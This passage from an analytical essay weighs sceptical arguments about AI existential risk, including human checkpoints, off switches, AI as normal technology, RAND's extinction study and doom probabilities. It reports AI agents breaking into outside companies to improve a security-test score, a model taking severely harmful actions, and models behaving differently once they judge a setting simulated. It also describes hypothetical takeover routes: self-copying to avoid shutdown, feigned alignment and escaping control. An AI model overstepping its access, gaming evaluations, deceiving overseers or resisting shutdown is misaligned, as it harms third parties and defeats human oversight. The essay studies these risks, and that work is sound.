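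Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the models had not trained on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

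## The case that people could stop a dangerous system

Some sceptics accept that a superintelligence is possible and might have harmful goals, but they expect people to stop it. AI systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply, so these sceptics think a superintelligence would need human help at every stage, which people could refuse to give. They deny step 4 of the risk argument, the claim that people may fail to notice or stop a dangerous system.

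### Five chances to refuse

Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide (a) whether to build it, (b) whether to give up control of the resources it runs on, (c) whether to automate the whole economy, (d) whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and (e) whether to switch it off if it becomes a threat.
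3. At every checkpoint people have a chance to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people are able to stop a superintelligence from destroying them.

Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer relies on checkpoint (a). In 2016, Schmidt suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, which relies on checkpoint (e). He did not account for malicious users, who would notice what was happening and want it to continue. By 2023 he was worried about such users.

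The argument's conclusion is that people *could* prevent disaster, while step 4 is that they may fail to. Both can be true, just as a smoker may be able to quit but never do so. To deny step 4, a skeptic has to show that people very probably *will* refuse at some checkpoint before it is too late.

Five checkpoints offer less protection if one cause could defeat several of them together. A race between companies would weaken people's resolve at every checkpoint, and a system that hid its intentions at one would probably hide them at the next. If each checkpoint had only a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, and they worked independently, the system would get past all five about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of conditions so bad that each checkpoint works only 10% of the time, and that otherwise each works about 67% of the time. The average for each checkpoint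 is still 50%, but the system gets past all five about 18% of the time.

In a 2023 *Noema* article quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Blake Richards and three co-authors base their case mainly on checkpoints (b) and (c). They argue that a superintelligence would need people to generate its power, make its chips and build its data centres. They expect it to recognise this and try to preserve us, because it would depend on us as we depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which they think is a long way off, and people could change course many times before then.

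An AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would kill everyone while it still needed them, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. We depend on plants and look after them, but we don't let them make our decisions. Dependence also gives workers power over an AI only if they know what they are working for and can refuse as a group, and a technician who repairs a data centre may not know what runs in it.

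### The off switch

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and they have little confidence in the later ones. A superintelligence with reason to keep running (step 3) would expect people to try to switch it off and would prepare for that. It could break into weapons systems that nobody had connected it to and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

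Much of this comes from the definition of superintelligence rather than from evidence, as Dean Ball has complained. Some of it is also harder than it sounds, because a copy of a leading model is little use without many specialised chips to run it, and somebody owns those chips and pays for their electricity.

But two of the difficulties can arise without a superintelligence. First, people have to be watching. By Mitchell's account, OpenAI's engineers could have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face incident at any time but weren't looking. Second, people have to accept the consequences of shutting the system down. A bank that had relied on AI for ten years couldn't switch it off overnight, just as a bank today couldn't do without computers. Schmidt assumed that people who noticed a danger would be free to act on it.

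Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists is more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. They may not recognise the danger, because new models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and methods for explaining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Agreement may also be hard to reach. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies won't behave better when more money is at stake.

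The companies' refusals to pause in 2023 are weak evidence for that. They had little sign of danger at the time, and the models they went on to build did not cause a catastrophe, so refusing may have been reasonable. Their behavior when they have a better reason to stop is stronger evidence, and they had such a reason in 2026.

### AI as normal technology

The best-developed case that people will keep control of AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their argument doesn't require anyone to spot a superintelligence in time. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades and with people in charge.

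They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers.

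People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals did adopt a more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases. It had done well in Epic's own tests partly because the data recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars improved by a cycle much like AlphaZero's, in which better performance produced better training data. The process took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because each round had to be safe on real roads.

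Narayanan and Kapoor also think that Pinker and Alexander are arguing about the wrong quantity. What matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and people have gained power mostly through tools rather than better brains. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably go on growing indefinitely. Alignment researchers try to make sure that a very powerful system would behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent any system from getting that much power, using methods that engineers already know:

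- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state, and circuit breakers that halt it when it passes a set limit
- "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each program only the access its task requires
- designs that let people reverse what a system has done.

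"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action an AI takes, because the person would soon approve everything without looking. It predicts that companies will adopt other safety controls largely out of self-interest. In its example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where carelessness has been profitable, as it once was in meatpacking and mining, regulation has stopped companies from competing by neglecting safety, because it made them bear the cost of the harm.

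This is a much better argument than Schmidt's, because it relies on many ordinary precautions instead of one moment of alarm. It is weaker if a system behaves well in trials and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but tests before release did not reveal how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 would behave.

They also admit that social media, unlike cars, caused harm that people could not easily trace to the product, so neither customers nor regulators punished it quickly. They leave out military AI altogether, a large omission in an argument about whether people would connect AI to weapons.

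### Can people with AI keep up with AI alone?

The case for control is stronger if an AI can't outwit people who have their own AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think it generally can't, except where speed is decisive, as in chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more here because a very persuasive machine could talk people into letting it past the checkpoints.

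*AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, compares this to chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one machine, which he said would beat a machine playing alone. By about 2013 the person added nothing. Chess may be a special case because of its speed, but predicting the shapes of proteins doesn't depend on speed, and according to the critique, people got stuck at about 40% accuracy on that task before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%.

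The evidence on the two predictions themselves is less clear. The critique cites an estimate by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would not refute the prediction unless the models went on to beat those forecasters by a good margin. On persuasion, the critique cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than human debaters. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't show that a machine could talk a guard into opening a gate.

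### The most reckless adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. Hospitals deliberate at length before buying prediction tools, but doctors can just open ChatGPT, and 76% of doctors in one study said they had used it in making clinical decisions. Two days before the group began writing, X had released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

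In the group's scenario, the only adopters that matter much are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply to them.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that control can replace alignment for long. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that your own software isn't working against you. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so it has to worry about disloyal staff as well as break-ins. The group thinks that controls like those on Narayanan and Kapoor's list are valuable while AI is near human level, mainly because they give people time to find something better.

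In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that millions of people can have access to a product without using it seriously. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor added that their argument doesn't depend on AI ceasing to improve, so a disappointing new model shouldn't persuade people to accept it. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

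Each side has good evidence about a different question. The average user determines how fast the economy changes, so widespread caution in places like hospitals will slow that change, but it does not protect against a single reckless laboratory.

In November 2025 both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and that companies should not automate AI research in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if AI able to do virtually everything people can do arrived within ten years, their view would have failed. So their confidence in human control depends partly on a forecast about step 1.

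### Adoption and autonomy in 2026

Figures on ordinary use still support Narayanan and Kapoor. In December 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American businesses used AI. In a third-quarter Gallup survey, 16% of employees said they used it at work every day. The journalist Derek Thompson found in the spring that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that had seemed easy to automate were growing.

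The evidence on autonomy favours their critics. The joint statement included a prediction that AI would mostly work as a tool, and could not operate by itself for long periods, until it could do virtually everything people can. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had not released the code, and that the agents might have copied existing programs. They nevertheless counted the experiment among mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The agents in Anthropic's break-ins had also worked for many hours.

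The Hugging Face incident is even harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, in which the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. OpenAI was only testing the agents when they broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No customer had to adopt the agents for this to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor could count internal testing as a kind of deployment, but then the AI companies are the adopters that matter, as the AI Futures Project said.

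Some institutions are asking for fewer restrictions on how they can use AI. *AI is not normal technology* reports that the Pentagon sought unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons.

### Whether people use the checkpoints

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the training of its own models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI also reported the incident to European regulators. The episode is the best recent evidence for the sceptic, because a system did limited damage, people noticed, and a company stopped work to its own disadvantage. If dangerous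 systems usually fail in small ways first, people will get more such warnings.

But one company's pause was temporary, and it came after the harm. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. In effect, people who work at checkpoint (a) were saying that it isn't ready for use. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were asking the American government to help build those tools in case they become necessary.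 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

Proposals for rules have become more demanding over the year. In June, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency and regulate AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. The tests would cover loss of control, automated research, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators behind three of the country's AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further than the June one but still opposed a general pause. The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump in September, has so far led six of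 them to promise to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

| Measure | What it provides | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | A request for tools to slow AI research if necessary | Nobody |
| State legislators' letter, September | A call for companies to agree on a common pace | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies, by their own promise |
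| Amodei's proposals, November | Outside tests, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Leading developers, if the proposals become law |

Only Amodei's proposals would let someone stop a company that wanted to continue. Audits are useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls of this kind, but an auditor who finds a danger still needs someone with the power to act. Meanwhile, the companies that endorsed the July statement have kept releasing stronger models.

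People who expect humanity to stay in control of AI also disagree about how to do so. Pinker's advice is not to build a dangerous machine. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in May 2026 that governments would struggle to enforce such a ban. Limiting nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. But the methods for building AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the leading models within months. The two would rather make society harder to damage, through better computer security and screening of the materials for biological weapons. If they are right about bans and Swoboda and colleagues are right about off switches, neither Pinker's approach nor Schmidt's is dependable.

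Researchers at the AI Futures Project are less pessimistic and think people can delay superintelligence, though not prevent it altogether. In July the group proposed postponing it until 2040 by slowing research and making AI companies more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even critics who expect the worst can therefore accept much of the claim that people could stop a dangerous system.

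Competition is the main reason people might not stop a dangerous system even if they could, and Axios compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each company scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

Fear can change those numbers. If a company believes that racing alone could end in disaster for itself too, its 4 might fall to 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did the same, and would mainly need a way to check. Reliable inspection is presumably one of the tools the July signatories want. But fear gives some people in the industry a reason to go faster, because they think the safest outcome is for their own careful company to get there first, as *AI is not normal technology*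 points out.

A company that considers the danger imaginary has no reason to change its numbers, and inspection alone wouldn't stop it. This is awkward for the sceptic, because people will refuse to build or run a dangerous system only if they believe it may be dangerous. The more widely they accept that there is nothing to fear, the less likely they are to use the checkpoints that were supposed to keep them safe.

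## The case that killing everyone is too hard

Even supposing that nobody stops a dangerous system in time, some sceptics reject the most alarming version of step 5, because killing everyone is much harder than defeating humanity. More than eight billion people are spread across cities, mountain villages, research stations and remote islands, and some of them would see the danger coming and hide.

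Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer, a RAND scientist, thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Reducing the population to about 8,000 would take a death rate of 99.9999%. The survivors would mostly be the people who were hardest to reach, so killing the rest would get progressively harder.

### RAND's search for a way to do it

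Vermeer tested this view with an engineer and a mathematician in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation didn't qualify. They also didn't consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction, only whether it could.

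They examined three routes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate.

| Route | What Vermeer's team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and scattered for existing arsenals to kill them all |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the team could not tell whether extinction was likely | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
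| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would contribute | Somebody would have to hide an enormous industrial effort |

These results are less comforting than some sceptics suggest. Vermeer and his colleagues called geoengineering "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), and left the question of pathogens open. Vermeer himself concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all one day. A Los Angeles Times columnist nevertheless wrote that the researchers thought the threats probably should be ruled out.

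Even the finding about nuclear weapons applies only to existing weapons. In remarks reported by The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agreed that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but added that a country that really wanted to could build an arsenal that might. Vermeer's team also warned that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

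The best support for the sceptics is the list of things an AI would need in order to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail to kill everyone. But Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI that meets all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

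Running without people is the hardest condition for an AI to meet at present. An AI that killed the people who operate power stations would soon lose its electricity, while some people were still alive. To avoid that, it would need many capable robots. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the humanoid robot Optimus. But this protection will weaken as robots improve and spread. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

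The claim that an AI would need to want to kill us is more doubtful. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, told the same reporters that an AI would not have to be malevolent. If it wanted to run more computers and didn't care about us, it might make the planet uninhabitable for us. Vermeer's team was right that nobody could carry out its three scenarios by accident, but those scenarios did not include machine industry destroying our habitat. That would require factories on a planetary scale that needed no human workers, so people would probably have lost control long before they began to die.

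The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, had already complained in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that any AI would still have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of another method. That is a reasonable request, and Soares's scenario is one possible answer, though it assumes an AI far more powerful than any that exists.

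Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, and watching for new diseases. These measures would make it harder for human attackers, as well as AI, to cause extinction.

### Two stories of extinction

The two best-known accounts of how AI might kill everyone are both partly fiction. The first is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's explicit premises include that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.

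The second of the book's three parts, as Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, is a story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes its makers' control, acquires money and human helpers, and secretly starts a plague that leaves people dependent on AI. It then builds machines that can operate without humans and uses up the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one illustration and expect real events to unfold differently, but they are confident about how they would end.

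In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", an AI pretends to share human goals while it cures diseases, ends poverty and runs more and more of the world. By 2030 people are in the way of its factories, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest. The scenario also has an ending in which people slow down and survive. When "AI 2027" was published in April 2025, its single most likely year for the decisive advances in AI was 2027, but its median estimates were later.

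Marcus thinks the book works as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take the risk seriously, but he finds its account of extinction unconvincing. He complains that people who predict doom keep "selling humanity short" and know nothing about how war works, although they are imagining the greatest war in history. He was kinder about the other story's aims in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, where he mostly welcomed its attempt to frighten people into acting.

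The columnist at Talking Points Memo agrees with Marcus that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it happening. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford University, said in a story carried by Scripps News that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to give their scenarios less weight. But Vermeer's team had the relevant expertise, began as sceptics, and still could not rule out extinction.

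Pinker quotes the end of "AI 2027" under the heading "Really? Really?" His disbelief is a weak argument, but his point about experiments supports a better one. In the story, a new weapon works almost perfectly on its first use, on nearly everyone at once. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a design would more likely fail, "otherwise, drug design would be very easy". He adds that laws and supply controls already keep chemical weapons rare, although knowledge of them is public.

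Xing's objection works best against an AI that acts from outside, for example by tricking a scientist into helping it, as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines. It works less well against "AI 2027", in which humans have already lost control by the time anyone dies. There the AI has been running much of the economy for years and would control the supplies itself.

### Is war like chess?

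Soares does not think the details matter much. He says we should worry about an AI that doesn't need our nuclear weapons, because it could "start from almost nothing" and develop its own or something more advanced. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that a claim is scientific only if evidence could disprove it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare facing such an AI to playing chess against the best program. You can't predict which moves will beat you, because you would have to play as well as the program does, but you can still be confident of losing. They argue that a story about how AI kills everyone is like a guess at how one such game might go, so finding a flaw in the story doesn't improve our chances of survival.

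The logic is sound, but people can be confident about chess because there is a long record of games between strong and weak players under the same rules. A lead of 1,600 rating points means odds of about ten thousand to one in the stronger player's favor. Nobody has a similar record of wars between people and superintelligent machines.

Chess also suits a clever player unusually well. Both sides can see the whole board, they start with equal forces, and pieces move instantly. A program can practise millions of games before it meets a human. In war, commanders have to guess where the enemy is, ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and nobody can practise conquering the Earth. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* makes the related objection that battles and societies may be too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to predict and control perfectly.

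This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to win without making mistakes, but it might win despite making many, as human conquerors have. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire with a small Spanish force, helped by smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. But the United States had far better weapons than the Taliban, yet failed to defeat them in twenty years. Superior ability helps in war, but it doesn't make the result as predictable as a game against a chess program.

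Even if Yudkowsky and Soares's chess analogy were perfect, it would show only that humanity would lose to AI, not that everyone would die, because the loser of a chess game usually still has several pieces on the board.

### Losing control without dying out

Conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they can get what they want with much less violence. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. The example makes conquest look too easy, since German troops had already invaded, and an AI would need its own soldiers or robots to occupy a country. But the Dutch were free again within five years because they had allies abroad, and there would be no such allies if an AI controlled the whole world.

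The Observatory adds that an AI in control could bring about extinction later, by any means and over any period. Hidden survivors are a serious obstacle during a war, but much less of one to a ruler with centuries to find them. A reader complained that this changes the question, because Vermeer's team had asked only about extinction. That is true, and the Observatory has not found an error in the team's calculations. But assessing existential risk in the wider sense still requires asking whether an AI could take control.

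Many people who worry about AI don't insist that it would kill everyone. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humanity would die out. The RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, in a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, described the existential risk of AI as the loss of meaningful human activity and of our connection with one another. That idea is much broader than permanent disempowerment and harder to test.

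People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

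AI could remove that dependence. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that let faster and cheaper machines decide. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Voters could try to protect their position, but the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This could happen even if no AI plotted against anyone and each one did exactly what its owner asked.

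Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that can live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many are undemocratic, though Norway is an exception. The precedent is only partial because oil states still need people to run them, and a fully automated state would not.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but have less and less influence over the direction of the economy and culture. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the more extreme outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. One contributor to this work, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks humanity could die out either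 suddenly, through a rogue AI, or gradually in this way.

This route avoids most of the obstacles that Vermeer's team found. It requires no weapons, deception or wish to harm anyone, so showing that extinction is difficult to cause doesn't rule it out. It does require AI that can replace people in nearly all their work, so it depends heavily on step 1.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a questionable assumption in this and similar scenarios, which is that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. AI companies need investors, customers, electricity and a steady supply of chips. If millions of people lost their incomes, falling demand, bank failures or riots could halt AI progress before the loss of control became permanent, though a collapse on that scale might itself be a catastrophe. The objection is stronger against the extreme outcome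 than against the milder one, in which people live comfortably on money that governments redistribute from AI companies and have much less reason to interrupt AI progress.

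## The case that doom probabilities are guesswork

The objections leave most of the five steps uncertain, so people on both sides state their conclusions as probabilities. A person's P(doom) is the chance they give that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In 2024 LeCun put his below 0.01%, while Yudkowsky puts his above 95%. Both have studied the question for years, yet their estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, so it is reasonable to suspect that they are guessing.

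Sceptics who call doom probabilities guesswork argue that nobody can measure the risk, and that governments shouldn't make expensive decisions based on a guess. This argument doesn't require them to claim that the risk is small.

### Forecasts or prophecies?

Vermeer calls extinction forecasts untestable "prophecies." In the remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he also objects that people usually portray them as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts.

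Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest version of this case in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

- **Counting similar cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these involved losing control to a machine.
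- **Deducing it from a reliable model.** Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
- **Trusting a forecaster's judgement.** This works for elections, where anyone can check the forecaster's record.

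Some skeptics argue that even an excellent forecasting record can't show whom to trust about extinction. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand, but that mistake would hardly affect their overall score. Under a common scoring rule, you would need to compare about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

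The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also distrusts the numbers. Predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Yet she thinks the forecasters who gave the lowest figures are probably closer to the truth. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor reject every estimate of the risk but say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. One of their readers asked how they could know, since uncertainty "cuts both ways". They partly answer this in a footnote by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence of how a restriction would affect the risk.

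Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of human extinction, but people can test parts of the argument beforehand. Scripps News makes a useful comparison with Elon Musk's dates for putting people on Mars, which anyone can check by asking whether SpaceX has a working vehicle or a lander. Researchers can similarly measure how much work AI does without help, whether models behave differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring them, and whether robots can keep a power station running. Some results from 2026 were worse than the sceptics expected. Vermeer's complaint applies best to the last steps of the risk argument, where forecasters have to imagine a conflict unlike any in history.

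In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the main debates about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. That describes the argument over electricity and the pace of adoption quite well, but it applies less well to whether a model hides what it is doing, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

Refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk zero. Someone who won't estimate whether a bridge will hold still has to decide whether to walk across it. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that what we do about the future often amounts to a bet on it, even if we haven't estimated the odds.

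### The world hasn't ended yet

In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer for The American Conservative says he is "a little skeptical" of the new set of scientists who give humanity ten years, because he has lived through earlier warnings of catastrophe. He remembers hiding under a flimsy school desk to practise for a Soviet attack. In the 1980s scientists warned of nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities would block out the sun, and after the Cold War people told him that climate change would kill everyone.

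But survivors would remember false alarms however great the danger had been. Suppose a thousand planets each face a 30% chance of extinction, and another thousand each face a 0.1% chance. About 700 of the first group and 999 of the second survive, and people on all of them remember a prediction of doom that failed. Survival is still some evidence of safety, but the ratio of survivors is only about 1.4 to 1. Surviving a long run of scares is stronger evidence. If each planet had faced five such dangers in turn, about 168 of the first group and 995 of the second would be left, a ratio of nearly six to one. That would be a reason to think the past dangers were small, but only weak direct evidence about a new one.

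The examples also differ from one another. Nuclear winter theory describes what would happen after a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one, so the prediction hasn't failed. Fear of such a war may also have helped prevent it. Mainstream climate scientists have mostly predicted severe damage rather than the death of everyone within a decade or two.

A better comparison is the fear that the first atomic test, in 1945, would set fire to the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it beforehand, but Hans Bethe had already calculated that it was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports. Experts later underestimated the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which Nielsen (2026) describes in *Which Future?*. Its designers expected the bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand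 others to serious radiation.

Bethe's calculations gave good grounds to dismiss the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI, so the fact that earlier fears proved wrong is a weak reason to dismiss this one. It is still a reason for some humility, as Carlsmith accepts. He has a background sense that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also admits that most of the people he talks to about AI risk were already worried about it.

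### Multiplying the steps

Many people share Shermer's complaint about a long series of ifs. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most doomsday scenarios rely on "compounding assumptions and intuitive leaps". To find out how much difference the compounding makes, Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

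| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
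| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
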